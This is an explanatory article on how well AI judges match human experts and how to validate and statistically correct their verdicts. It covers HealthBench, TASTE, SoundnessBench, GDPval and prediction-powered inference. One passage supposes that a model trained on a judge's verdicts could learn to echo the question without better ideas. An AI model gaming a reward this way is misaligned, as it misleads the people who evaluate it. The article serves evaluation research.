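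Missing material does more damage when a model acts on the judge's feedback. In the study, models revised responses to instructions with checkable requirements, such as a word limit. Before revision, the responses met 84% of the requirements. After revision, they met 70% when the judge giving feedback had seen only the response, 88% when it had also seen the instructions, and 87% when the model was told to revise without feedback. In a less extreme case, where the judge saw the user's request but not the detailed requirements, its feedback lowered the share by 8 points.

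### How HealthBench marks an open answer

The best-studied example of rubric judging is HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations that OpenAI released in 2025. Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) describe how it works in *JHealthBench-L*. Physicians wrote criteria for each conversation, with positive points for things a good reply should contain and negative points for errors or safety risks. A judge decides whether the reply meets each criterion, and the points produce a score as they do in the rubric for the sky request.

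To validate the judge, researchers compare its yes-or-no decisions with physicians' decisions. The validation set contains 60,896 decisions by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026, *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*). Each case pairs one reply with one criterion, and two physicians judged nearly every case. The cases cover 34 criteria that apply to many conversations, so the set provides less evidence of how well the judge applies criteria that physicians wrote for a single conversation.

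The usual measure is macro F1, which gives "met" and "not met" equal weight:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

macro F1 = ½ (F1 for "met" + F1 for "not met")

For "met", TP is the number of cases that both the judge and the physician call met, FP the number that only the judge calls met, and FN the number that only the physician calls met. The calculation for "not met" works the same way.

Raw agreement can be misleadingly high, because physicians called 77% of the criteria met. A judge could agree with them 77% of the time by always answering "met", without assessing the responses. Its macro F1 would be only 0.435, the average of 0.87 for "met" and 0 for "not met". A judge that answered "met" at random 77% of the time would have a macro F1 of 0.50. Other medical benchmarks, such as *ClinConsensus* (2026), use macro F1 for the same reason.

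### Do HealthBench judges match physicians?

GPT-4.1, the original judge, had a macro F1 of 0.709, which is about how well physicians agreed with one another. *MeditronFO* (Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the 29,511 cases with a different judge, Gemma-4-31B, which scored 0.698, compared with 0.672 for physicians. Hisada and colleagues found that physicians scored higher than the judges on a subset of the English data, with 0.728 compared with 0.667–0.674.

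The judges therefore seem roughly level with a single physician on these criteria, and which one scores higher depends on the choice of cases. A judge that scores slightly higher isn't necessarily a better clinician, since it can gain by choosing the more common opinion, as on MT-Bench. Matching physicians is also a modest standard here, because all of these figures are closer to the 0.50 that random answers would score than to 1.

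Breaking the answer into yes-or-no questions has not removed human disagreement. Physicians split on 22.5% of the cases. Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences in physicians' strictness accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in their decisions. The criterion they were applying accounted for 15.8%, and the remaining 81.8% was specific to the case. The criterion also explained little about where physicians disagreed, so rewording criteria may not help much. Missing context or ambiguous phrasing in the conversation more than doubled the odds of a split, while genuine medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. Adding missing details to the prompts may therefore help, although this factor explains only about 3% of the variation.

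*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) uses the fairer comparison, with a held-out person. It scores each of three senior physicians against the verdict of the other two, and a fourth settles any split. The judge passes if its macro F1 reaches the lower quartile of the physicians' scores, or if its 95% confidence interval includes their average. The second condition is too generous, because a smaller sample widens the interval and makes a mediocre judge more likely to pass.

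### One rubric or many small questions?

HealthBench's success might suggest that splitting a rubric into smaller questions always helps. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organisation RAND, found the opposite on four sets of responses that experts had graded. One set contained argumentative essays, two covered biology, and one tested whether models had complied with harmful requests. The team compared five ways of using a judge:

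| Method | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Single rubric | The judge applies the whole rubric at once | Largest and most consistent gain |
| List of items | The judge works through an itemised list | No consistent advantage, but may suit small models or long lists |
| Criteria decomposition | The rubric is broken into smaller criteria | Consistently worse than simpler methods |
| Metaprompting | A model rewrites the rubric first | Often added noise |
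| Prompt optimisation | Software called DSPy searches for a better prompt | Often fitted its artificial practice data too closely |

Compared with baseline judges, the single rubric reduced the average distance from the experts' marks by 9 to 25 percentage points of the scale. At least one baseline used a very small model, GPT-4.1 Nano, so some of that gain may come from the model rather than the method. The ranking of the five methods is better evidence than the size of the gain. In a small pilot, the best judge also matched or beat people without expert training, at less than a thousandth of the cost.

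The conflict with HealthBench is smaller than it looks. HealthBench's physicians wrote both the criteria and the points for each, so the total is the intended score by definition. Essay markers usually give one overall mark, and nobody knows exactly how they weighed argument against grammar. Splitting that mark into parts forces the researcher to guess the weights, and a wrong guess can outweigh any gain in clarity. This explanation is an inference from how the tasks differ, but it would also account for Lin's finding that detailed criteria added almost nothing once the judge had the official answer.

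Rao and Callison-Burch more directly compared having judges read all of a rubric's criteria together with having them read one at a time. The judges returned a verdict on each criterion in both cases. The choice changed individual accuracy figures but none of the study's main conclusions.

### Different judges make the same mistakes

One of those conclusions is that a second judge adds little protection. Rao and Callison-Burch examined the wrong verdicts in which Jev, the judge that returns only probabilities, was most confident. Three ordinary AI judges from different companies gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time. If their errors had been independent of Jev's, the figure would have been about 50.3%.

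The judges also agreed with one another more than with people on every set that used ordered levels. The table shows agreement on four of those sets, measured with a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. The last column compares each human rater with the average of the others.

| Material | Judges with one another | Judges with the human label | One person with the others |
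|---|---|---|---|
| Essays by learners of English | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| Single turns of dialogue | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Whole dialogues | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Long answers to "explain like I'm five" questions | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.39 |

The essays give the clearest evidence that the judges share a fault, because people agreed with one another far more than the judges agreed with people. On the other three sets, the judges matched the human label at least as well as one person matched the others. An "error" on those sets is a disagreement with a noisy label, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable verdicts.

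Either way, such agreement limits the benefit of combining judges. When Jev passed its uncertain verdicts to a second judge, accuracy rose by at most 2.7 points over the best single judge, even though the researchers chose the cut-off using the correct answers. Switching to each company's more expensive model didn't fix the problem.

### What a checklist leaves out

Scoring with a checklist rewards answers that cover more of the criteria, and longer answers have more chances to do so. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues trained Apertus-70B on medical material, which raised its HealthBench score from 39.4% to 49.3% but also made its answers longer. Adjusted for length, the scores were 35.7% before training and 40.3% after, so the gain fell from 9.9 points to 4.6. Across the six models they trained, completeness improved the most, while communication quality got worse in four.

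Rubric criteria also reflect the assumptions of the people who wrote them. Hisada and colleagues adapted 79 HealthBench conversations for Japan, where the emergency number, medicines and guidelines are different. In one case, swapping in the name of a Japanese cough syrup without further changes would have penalised an accurate statement about its ingredients. The judge's verdicts under the adapted rubric differed from those under a plain translation on 17.7% of the reworded criteria, compared with 7.3% from grading variation alone. The ranking of 18 models stayed much the same (a rank correlation of 0.817), so a ranking can be stable even when many verdicts on individual answers are wrong.

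The most serious omission is an error that nobody anticipated. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) had a model insert one error into each answer to a set of medical questions, leaving the rest unchanged. The errors were of 13 kinds, including wrong doses, missed drug interactions and invented studies. Clinicians reviewed 117 pairs of original and altered answers from HealthBench, and in 80.3% of their reviews they thought the error could change the diagnosis or treatment.

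The judge then scored both versions with the benchmark's own rubric. On all three benchmarks in the study, the most common result was a tie. The researchers summarise the results with a paired AUROC:

AUROC = share of pairs where the original scores higher + ½ × share of ties

A value of 0.5 means the rubric doesn't distinguish the original from the version with the error. HealthBench scored highest of the three at 0.599, which means the original won only about 20 percentage points more often. Some errors were minor and the originals may have contained mistakes too, so a perfect score wasn't realistic. But wrong doses, which clinicians agreed could change treatment, were among the errors that rubrics caught least often.

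A physician writing a rubric can foresee that a good answer should send someone with chest pain to hospital, but no one can list every wrong dose a model might suggest. Adding criteria helps only if they cover the specific fact that the answer gets wrong. On a separate set of difficult errors, removing the criteria that checked specific facts lowered AUROC from 0.792 to 0.662 and raised the share of ties from 3.6% to 39%.

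Farrow and colleagues tried two remedies. With a criterion added for each kind of error, the judge caught 90.6% of invented evidence and 61.8% of treatment errors, but it also called real studies fabricated, especially those published after its training. The second remedy broke each answer into claims and searched for evidence on each one, to supply the missing source material. On 380 pairs that the rubric had scored equally, this found about 78% of the inserted errors. It also flagged claims in 55.3% of the original answers, but no expert had checked those answers, so the researchers couldn't tell how many flags were false alarms.

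## How well do judges match experts where the task itself calls for judgement?

On some tasks, such as choosing the more promising of two research proposals, even an expert can't point to a fact that settles the verdict. The expert has to weigh how much the question matters, whether the method can answer it and whether someone has already done the work, and no rubric sets those weights in advance. Current AI judges match experts poorly on research proposals, and experts agree well with each other only on their clearest cases.

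### How TASTE collected expert preferences

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can pick the AI safety proposal that an experienced researcher prefers. It started with 93 proposals that people had written for the Anthropic Fellows Program. For each one, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote questions that might have prompted it, such as how to anticipate attacks that a safety test never tried. The same model then wrote new proposals of 200–250 words. After several rounds of selection, 135 proposals remained, three for each of 45 questions. Because one model wrote them all, differences in polish reveal little about which is better.

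Ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, scored the proposals from 1 (a typical idea from a language model) to 5 (an idea worthy of a full-time alignment researcher). Four of them read each set of three proposals. They scored alone, then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. They also rated their confidence in each set as weak, medium or strong.

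The table shows how often one researcher's preference matched those of the two researchers in the other pair. It covers proposals written for the same question and leaves out ties.

| Preferences included | Comparisons | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 328 | 53% |
| All, after discussion | 285 | 49% |
| Strong confidence, before discussion | 70 | 59% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion | 58 | 68% |
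| Strong confidence, after discussion, scores at least 2 points apart | 18 | 83% |

Discussion by itself didn't raise agreement. It seems to have helped only when the researcher ended up confident, and the rise from 59% to 68% comes from so few comparisons that it could be chance. But partners can't have produced the rise by persuading each other, because the test uses the other pair.

The recorded discussions suggest why talking doesn't resolve every disagreement. In 17% of cases, one of the researchers had misread the proposal, and in 9%, one didn't know of relevant earlier work. A conversation can fix both problems. But 23% of disagreements came from different expectations about, for example, how well a technique would work, and 21% came from weighing importance, tractability and novelty differently.

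### Keeping only the confident verdicts

To build the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence in both scores after discussion. That researcher's preference became the label. The two proposals could answer different questions, which gave 166 pairs. One proposal appeared in 40 of them, so the team limited each proposal to ten pairs, leaving 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals.

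Often no single researcher besides the labeller had scored both proposals in a pair, so the team estimated how well people do by drawing a score for each proposal from the researchers who hadn't discussed it with the labeller. The higher-scoring proposal matched the label on 77.4% of the 85 pairs that didn't tie. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%. The first figure depends on which pairs the cap removes, and ranged from 70% to 82% when the team varied that choice at random.

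This human baseline is fairer than most because the scores behind it weren't used to set the label or choose the pair. However, the team used the same data to check that its filters raised agreement, which may inflate the 77% slightly.

Without a filter, the test would be almost useless, because two researchers agree only 53% of the time and a judge that tossed a coin would do about as well as a researcher. But only 18 of the 285 comparisons made after discussion pass both the confidence filter and the two-point rule, and those 18 are not typical of the task. A score on TASTE therefore doesn't measure how a judge would handle the close calls that make up most of a real shortlist.

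Filtering by confidence also gives more weight to researchers who often feel sure. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 labels, another supplied 27, and four supplied none, so TASTE largely measures how well a judge predicts two people's preferences.

### Are the models better than guessing?

The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, matched the label on 60% of pairs. The others ranged from 41% to 59%. With 92 pairs, the sampling error is large:

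standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.60 × 0.40 / 92) ≈ 0.051

The 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors, or 10 points, on either side of the estimate, so Fable 5's true accuracy could be anywhere from 50% to 70%. The real uncertainty is somewhat larger because pairs that share a proposal aren't independent.

It is doubtful that Fable 5 did better than chance, though Baig and colleagues describe it as narrowly above. Its score of 60% means about 55 correct pairs, where guessing would give 46 on average. A single model that guessed would get at least 55 right only about 4% of the time, but if 19 models guessed independently, the chance that at least one would do so is about half. The 19 scores average 51.8%, and their standard deviation of about 5 points is almost exactly what guessing would produce, so the order of the models means very little.

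The evidence for a gap between models and people is stronger. The human estimate of 77% lies outside Fable 5's interval, and most models were much further behind.

Fable 5's accuracy also differed between the two kinds of pairs. It scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, according to the summary by Baig and colleagues. Its overall score therefore implies that it got only about 4 of the 18 same-question pairs right, when guessing would give 9. A judge that does this much worse than guessing is probably responding to something the researchers ignored.

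The models' errors on same-question pairs probably come from considering how well each proposal answers its question. The instructions told the researchers not to dwell on this, because all the proposals answered well enough. The models had the same instructions but relied on it in 42% of their explanations for same-question pairs, compared with 5% for the other pairs. Hiding the question raised the models' accuracy on same-question pairs by 17 percentage points, or about three of the 18 pairs.

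The 69% is well above chance, so Fable 5 may have some ability to compare proposals. People agreed 79% of the time on different-question pairs, which would make the gap about 10 points instead of 17. Splitting a small set after seeing the results can easily exaggerate a pattern, though, so a new set of pairs would be a better test.

The prompt also affects the models' scores. For the main results, the team asked each model to predict how a particular researcher had scored the proposals. When the team asked for the model's own judgement instead, Claude Opus 5 rose from 51% to 62%, Claude Sonnet 5 fell from 52% to 46%, and Fable 5 stayed at 60%. Without the researchers' instructions, Fable 5 scored 46%.

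### Did anyone have enough time?

The researchers had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals and another 60 minutes to discuss them, or about ten minutes per proposal in total. Someone choosing a four-month project would normally take longer and look up earlier work. The study compares the answers of researchers who had discussed the proposals with single model answers based on the prompt alone. Both the researchers and the models might have done better with more resources.

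A reasoning model might not need a staged discussion, because it can use a larger thinking budget to reconsider its own view. When Baig and colleagues varied that budget, Fable 5 rose from 48% at low effort to 60% at maximum effort in comparing two proposals, and from 46% to 58% in scoring them one at a time. No other model improved in both formats.

This answers only part of the objection. More thinking clearly isn't enough for most of the models, but thinking can't supply a fact the model doesn't know. A literature search might, and a debate between models might expose a misreading. The study tested neither, so its results apply only to models judging alone from a short text.

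### Approving weak research plans

*SoundnessBench* tests a narrower judgement than TASTE does, namely whether the planned experiments could test the hypothesis at all. To build it, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) started with 35,209 submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference whose reviewers score each paper's soundness separately from its overall merit. They kept papers whose reviewers were fairly confident and gave similar scores. They labelled papers with an average soundness score of 3 or more "high soundness" and those with 2 or less "low soundness", and dropped the rest. Gemini 2.5 Pro then reduced each paper to a proposal that included its hypothesis and experimental plan but not its results. The final set has 1,099 proposals, 641 high and 458 low.

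Twelve models assessed each proposal under two prompts: a standard request for a structured assessment, and a strict instruction to reject the proposal unless the idea and the experiments were clearly strong.

| Judge | Low approved, standard | High approved, standard | Low approved, strict | High approved, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.0% | 99.4% | 60.7% | 76.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.3% | 98.1% | 23.6% | 60.4% |
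| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.8% | 97.2% | 27.8% | 66.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.4% | 74.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average of 12 | 74.0% | 91.8% | 19.9% | 36.2% |

With the standard prompt, the models approved about three quarters of the low-soundness proposals. The strict prompt mostly replaced this leniency with the opposite error, rejecting high-soundness proposals. The gap between the approval rates for high-soundness and low-soundness proposals averaged 17.8 percentage points with the standard prompt and 16.3 with the strict one. On average, then, the wording changed how readily the models approved proposals but hardly changed how well they told good from bad.

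The strict prompt affected individual judges very differently. Opus 4.6 became more discerning, and the difference grew from 25.4 to 38.6 points. GPT-5.4 had been the best of the twelve at 39.2 points, but it rejected everything under the strict prompt. An evaluator can't know which wording suits a judge without trying it on labelled proposals.

TASTE would miss this problem. A judge that has to choose between two proposals can't approve both, so its general optimism never shows.

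The models can detect gross faults. When Ho and colleagues altered 100 good proposals so that the experiments no longer matched the hypothesis, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. It is worse at detecting the subtler flaws that cause real papers to fail. Access to the literature didn't solve this problem, as a system that retrieves related papers still approved 65.7% of the weak proposals at its best threshold, on the subset where its assessments were most complete.

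### What reviewers' scores can stand for

The ICLR reviewers had read finished papers, while the models saw only proposals. A low soundness score may reflect a plan that could never have worked, but it may also reflect sloppy execution or results that don't support the conclusion, which a proposal can't show. Some of the models' "errors" might therefore be reasonable judgements of the proposals. Conference reviewers are also inconsistent, as the NeurIPS experiment with two committees showed, although keeping only papers on which the reviewers agreed reduces that problem.

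To check whether missing results explained the models' optimism, Ho and colleagues had 12 machine-learning researchers judge 327 of the proposals from the same kind of information the models had, with one researcher per proposal. Under the standard prompt, the models approved 64.8% of the proposals the researchers judged unsound, compared with 65.3% of those labelled unsound from the reviewers' scores. The rates were almost the same, so missing results don't explain the optimism.

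The published rates also imply that the experts and the reviewers agreed on about 260 of the 327 proposals (80%), with a kappa of about 0.53. The experts rejected about 50 of the 119 proposals that reviewers had scored high, but approved only about 17 of the 208 that reviewers had scored low. Perhaps good results had reassured the reviewers about plans that look thin on paper.

Treating the experts as one more judge of the reviewers' labels gives a rough human baseline:

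| Who judged the 327 proposals | Low approved | High approved | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 models, standard prompt | 65.3% | 83.5% | 18.2 |
| 12 models, strict prompt | 15.8% | 26.7% | 10.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, standard prompt | 45.6% | 83.2% | 37.6 |
| Human experts | 8% | 58% | 50 |

Sonnet 4.6 was the best model at separating the two groups on this subset. The experts were stricter and separated them better, though still far from perfectly. Reviewers' scores are therefore a rough measure of soundness. They are accurate enough to show that a judge approves too many proposals, but not to establish whether it was wrong about a particular one.

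### Professional work

The gap between judge and human agreement is smaller on GDPval, a benchmark OpenAI published in 2025. It covers work from 44 occupations, such as legal briefs and nursing care plans. Professionals compare two pieces of finished work without knowing who produced them. OpenAI's automated grader agreed with the professionals 66% of the time, while the professionals agreed with one another 71%.

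The gap is 5 points on GDPval and 17 on TASTE, but only half of that difference comes from the judge. GDPval's grader scores 6 points higher than Fable 5 did on TASTE, and GDPval's human baseline is 6 points lower. TASTE's baseline is high because of the filter. On its unfiltered comparisons, researchers agreed 53% of the time, so a judge could have come within a few points of them by guessing. The two benchmarks also treat ties differently, so the comparison is rough.

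Differences between the tasks probably explain some of the remaining gap. A work assignment comes with a description of what the client needs, and a judge can see that a section is missing or a total is wrong. Judging a research proposal requires predicting how experiments will turn out, and many of the TASTE researchers disagreed with each other about those predictions.

### Rewarding and selecting alignment research

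Some alignment research doesn't need a judge to assess how promising an idea is, because benchmarks can measure the results, though benchmarks can be flawed too. Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents propose training methods to reduce ten alignment failures, including deception and sycophancy, that public benchmarks already measure. The best methods significantly reduced the failures, and the gains carried over to a held-out benchmark and to larger models.

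Models also show good research judgement when experiments give them feedback. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended AI research problems and had them design experiments, which a separate coding agent carried out. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt on each task (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). This result is compatible with TASTE because a model in TasteVal works on a fixed problem and learns from each result, while a TASTE judge has to compare different problems before anyone has run an experiment. Opus 5.5 is also newer than the models in the TASTE study.

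The risk is greatest for research whose value nobody can yet measure, such as forecasting the dangers of future systems. Suppose a lab has 100 proposals, of which 20 are sound, and uses a judge with the average approval rates from SoundnessBench. With the standard prompt, the judge approves about 18 of the sound proposals and 59 of the unsound ones. Only 24% of the approved proposals are sound, compared with 20% before filtering. The strict prompt raises that to 31% but rejects 13 of the 20 sound proposals. Neither prompt filters proposals well, although a judge could still save time by removing plans with gross faults.

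Using such a judge as a reward could do more harm than using it as a filter. If a judge favours proposals that answer the question most directly, a model trained on its verdicts can learn to echo the question without having better ideas. The same-question pairs in TASTE make this a reasonable worry, but neither TASTE nor SoundnessBench trained a model this way, so the size of the effect is unknown.

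Neither study carried out the proposals to see which led to useful research. The TASTE labels record what experienced people preferred after about ten minutes per proposal, so a judge that disagreed with them may sometimes have picked the better project. Baig and colleagues suggest using TASTE to check whether new training methods improve a model's research judgement. With 92 pairs, a method would need to raise accuracy by roughly 14 percentage points for the improvement to stand out clearly from sampling error, assuming the model's mistakes with and without the method were unrelated.

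## How can a judge be validated on open-ended responses and its results corrected?

To validate a judge, a researcher asks qualified people to rate a sample of the responses the judge will grade, then checks how often the judge passes the good ones and fails the bad ones. The researcher can use the same ratings to correct the judge's overall results. Correction only helps much if the judge is already fairly good at telling good responses from bad. With a poor judge, the corrected result can be less precise than an estimate from the human ratings alone.

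### Building the validation set

The researcher should first define what a score means, because raters can't apply an undefined standard. Suppose they are rating explanations, written for a ten-year-old, of why the sky is blue. They could be asked whether the child would come away with a correct idea of the cause. If they were asked only whether the explanation is good, each rater would have to decide how to weigh accuracy, completeness and suitability for a child. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) tested judges for an AI coach for dental hygiene students. They used a judge only for qualities that a rubric can define, and ordinary code for anything with a checkable answer.

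The responses used to validate a judge should come from its intended use, because its agreement with people depends heavily on which prompts and models are in the set. The set should also include enough bad responses to show whether the judge catches them, and a random sample may contain too few. In the code-feedback study by Jain and colleagues, only about 7.5% of comments were invalid, so 246 random comments would include about 18 invalid ones. The researcher can add responses from weaker models, but the enlarged set no longer shows how common bad responses are. Adding responses because the judge failed them is riskier, because it distorts the judge's measured error rates unless the researcher reweights the results.

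At least three qualified people should rate each response independently, because the fairest human baseline compares one person's rating with the pooled rating of at least two others.

The researcher should then set aside a test portion of the responses while adjusting the judge's prompt. If ten prompts each have a true agreement of 80%, and their errors are independent, the best of the ten will score about 86% on average by luck when each is tried on 100 responses. Scoring the chosen prompt on responses that weren't used to choose it removes that advantage. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, notes that tools for building judges rarely separate the data used to adjust the prompt from the data used to test it.

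### Running the judge

A pairwise judge should see each pair in both orders, because repeating the same order can't reveal position bias. Any judge should mark each response more than once. The settings should match those of the real evaluation. Norman and colleagues also turn off response caching, because a cache would return the stored verdict and make the judge look perfectly consistent.

The researcher should look at the judges' raw output before calculating agreement. In Jain and colleagues' study, 9.7% of the verdicts were missing, mostly because judges hadn't followed the required format. Repairing the data reduced the missing share to 3.5%, and the largest error of a 14-judge majority vote fell from 14.8 to 4.8 points. DeShong and colleagues also look for marks outside the scale, duplicated columns and judges that give every response the same mark.

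The researcher can then report the judge's agreement beside the human baseline and list sensitivity and specificity separately, since overall agreement can be high simply because most responses are good.

Reading the bad responses that the judge passed is also useful, because it can show whether the rubric left something out or the judge needed a source document. In the code-feedback study, more than a quarter of the invalid comments got past all 14 judges, so another judge might not have caught them.

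### Control responses

Some checks need no human ratings because the right mark is obvious in advance.

| Control response | Expected mark | Likely fault if the mark is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| An empty answer | The lowest | The scoring program is faulty, or the judge gives credit by default |
| A known good answer | At or near the highest | The judge is too strict, or the rubric is too narrow |
| A good answer to another question | The lowest, or close to it | The judge rewards polish without checking relevance |
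| A restatement of the prompt | The lowest, or close to it | The judge rewards familiar words from the question |

*GPBAM* (Al Zubaer, Wendlinger et al., 2026) used the last three controls on a benchmark of 81 exam cases in German public law. Each case asks for a full legal opinion, and the reference solutions average about 7,000 words. Three AI judges marked every answer against the reference, and the answer's score was their median mark out of 100. The reference solution scored 100 in all 81 cases. The solution to a different case scored 0, even though it was long and expertly written, and a restatement of the facts also scored 0.

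These controls are easy to pass because the judges could see the reference solution. They only had to notice that one answer was identical to it and the others had little to do with it. A better test of the top of the scale would use a second good solution that another expert wrote independently. A harder test of relevance would use a good answer to a closely related question. For the sky request, that could be an explanation of why sunsets are red.

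Controls at the two ends of the scale also provide little evidence about the accuracy of marks in the middle, where the 32 tested models scored between 4.8 and 76.4. Al Zubaer and colleagues had a stronger model, Claude Opus 5, mark 21 of the essays. It ranked them much as the three judges had (correlation 0.85), but its marks rose by only 5.6 points for every 10-point rise in theirs. Its marks were close to theirs on weak essays but lower on better ones, apparently because the three judges were more forgiving of invented legal provisions and reversed conclusions. No people have graded the essays, so nobody knows which marks are closer to a German examiner's.

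A researcher can test the middle of the scale by damaging a good answer in steps, for example by removing one key point and then adding a false claim. The score should fall at each step. A simple control for a pairwise judge is to show it the same answer twice, which should produce a tie.

### How many responses?

The number of responses needed to estimate agreement to within a margin d is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

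where p is the expected agreement and 1.96 gives a 95% confidence interval. For 80% agreement and a margin of 5 points, n is 3.84 × 0.16 / 0.0025, or about 246. Halving the margin to 2.5 points takes four times as many, about 980. The formula treats the responses as independent, so 246 responses to 50 prompts give a wider margin than 246 responses to different prompts.

Specificity needs its own calculation because it depends only on the bad responses. With 18 of them, a specificity of 0.40 has a margin of error of about 23 points. Reducing that to 10 points takes about 93 bad responses. Finding that many by random sampling would mean rating roughly 1,240 comments in a set like the code-feedback one, which is the main reason to seek out bad responses deliberately.

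### Correcting a pass rate

A judge's results can still need correction when it agrees closely with people. Researchers often report that a judge agrees well with people, then run statistical tests on its marks as if people had given them. In simulations, Arawjo found that this produces too many false discoveries. For many measures of agreement on numerical marks, the risk was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". A plausible reason is that a very consistent judge adds little random noise, so even a slight bias towards one system looks statistically significant.

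For pass/fail verdicts, the researcher can reverse the formula that predicts a judge's pass rate from its error rates:

corrected pass rate = (observed pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists have used this correction since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to AI judges. If a judge with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.40 passes 81% of responses, the corrected rate is

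(0.81 + 0.40 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.40 − 1) = 0.21 / 0.35 = 0.60

The correction removes 21 points of leniency but makes the estimate much less precise, because dividing by 0.35 multiplies any error in the observed rate by about 2.9. With 1,000 judged responses, the standard error rises from 1.24 points for the observed 81% to 3.54 points for the corrected 60%. The margin of error rises from 2.4 to 6.9 points, even if the researcher knows the judge's error rates exactly.

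In practice, the error rates are also estimates. Lee and colleagues include their uncertainty in the variance:

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

Here p is the observed pass rate on n responses, θ is the corrected rate, q₁ and q₀ are the sensitivity and specificity, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of good and bad responses that people rated. If people rated 120 good and 80 bad responses, the margin grows to 15.6 points, which gives an interval from about 44% to 76% around the corrected estimate of 60%.

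If people had rated 200 random responses without using the judge, the margin would have been smaller, at 6.8 points for a 60% pass rate. Lee and colleagues work out when a corrected judge is more precise than the same number of human ratings alone. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least about 85%, even in the most favourable case, where half the responses are good. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena met this condition, although GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, an easier set.

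### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference makes better use of the same human ratings. The judge rates every response, and people rate a random portion. The researcher subtracts people's average rating on that portion from the judge's, then subtracts this difference from the judge's average on the rest.

Suppose people rate 200 responses and pass 60%, while the judge passes 81% of the same 200. The judge's pass rate is 21 points too high. If it passes 83% of another 1,000 responses, the corrected rate for those is 83 − 21, or 62%. This method needs no separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity, and it also works for scores on a scale.

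A refinement called PPI++ controls how much the judge counts:

estimate = people's rate + λ × (judge's rate on unrated responses − judge's rate on rated responses)

If λ is 0, the estimate is the human rate of 60%, and the judge has no effect. If λ is 1, the estimate is 62%, as before. PPI++ uses the λ that gives the smallest variance, so a poor judge gets little weight. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) give variance formulas for these methods and prove that prediction-powered inference is more precise than the sensitivity and specificity formula in large samples.

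The table applies the formulas to two judges, each with a sensitivity of 0.95. In both cases 60% of responses are truly good, people rate 200 random responses, and the judge rates another 1,000. The figures are 95% margins of error in percentage points.

| Method | Specificity 0.40 | Specificity 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, uncorrected | ±2.4, but 21 points too high | ±3.0, but 1 point too high |
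| People alone | ±6.8 | ±6.8 |
| Sensitivity and specificity formula | ±15.6 | ±5.5 |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±7.0 | ±4.8 |
| PPI++ | ±6.2 | ±4.3 |

PPI++ makes 200 human ratings as informative as about 510 with the better judge, but only about 238 with the poor one, which may not justify the effort. Arawjo's rule of thumb leads to the same conclusion. Under this rule, the squared correlation between the judge's marks and people's should be at least 0.4 for the judge to be worth using, and a judge below 0.2 is too poor to use. In the table, the better judge has a squared correlation of 0.73 and the poor one 0.19.

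Chat preferences are a hard case for these methods. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with people on only 68.34% of chatbot comparisons. The study therefore trains a classifier to predict where the judge and people will agree, so researchers can use the judge where its verdicts are most informative.

Very small samples also cause trouble, because the best λ is itself an estimate. Arawjo's software, evalstats, adjusts for this and doesn't report results from fewer than 15 human ratings. Most of these methods assume that the choice of which responses people rate doesn't depend on earlier ratings, according to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), although newer versions can allow for such dependence. If a team sends people only the responses on which judges disagree, it can't treat those responses as a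 random sample.

### When correction fails

Correcting two models' scores with the same error rates can make the comparison worse if the judge's error rates differ between the models. Suppose two models each give good responses 60% of the time. The judge's specificity is 0.40 on model A but 0.20 on model B, whose mistakes are subtler. It passes 81% of A's responses and 89% of B's. Correcting both scores with A's error rates gives 60% for A and 83% for B, which widens B's false lead from 8 points to 23.

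Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this problem in real data when comparing Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on MMLU-Pro biology questions, where the answer key gives each model's true accuracy. The table shows Gemma's estimated lead over Qwen, with Mistral Large as the judge.

| Method | Estimated lead, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | +4.8 | |
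| Judge alone, uncorrected | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Formula, same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Formula, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate human labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

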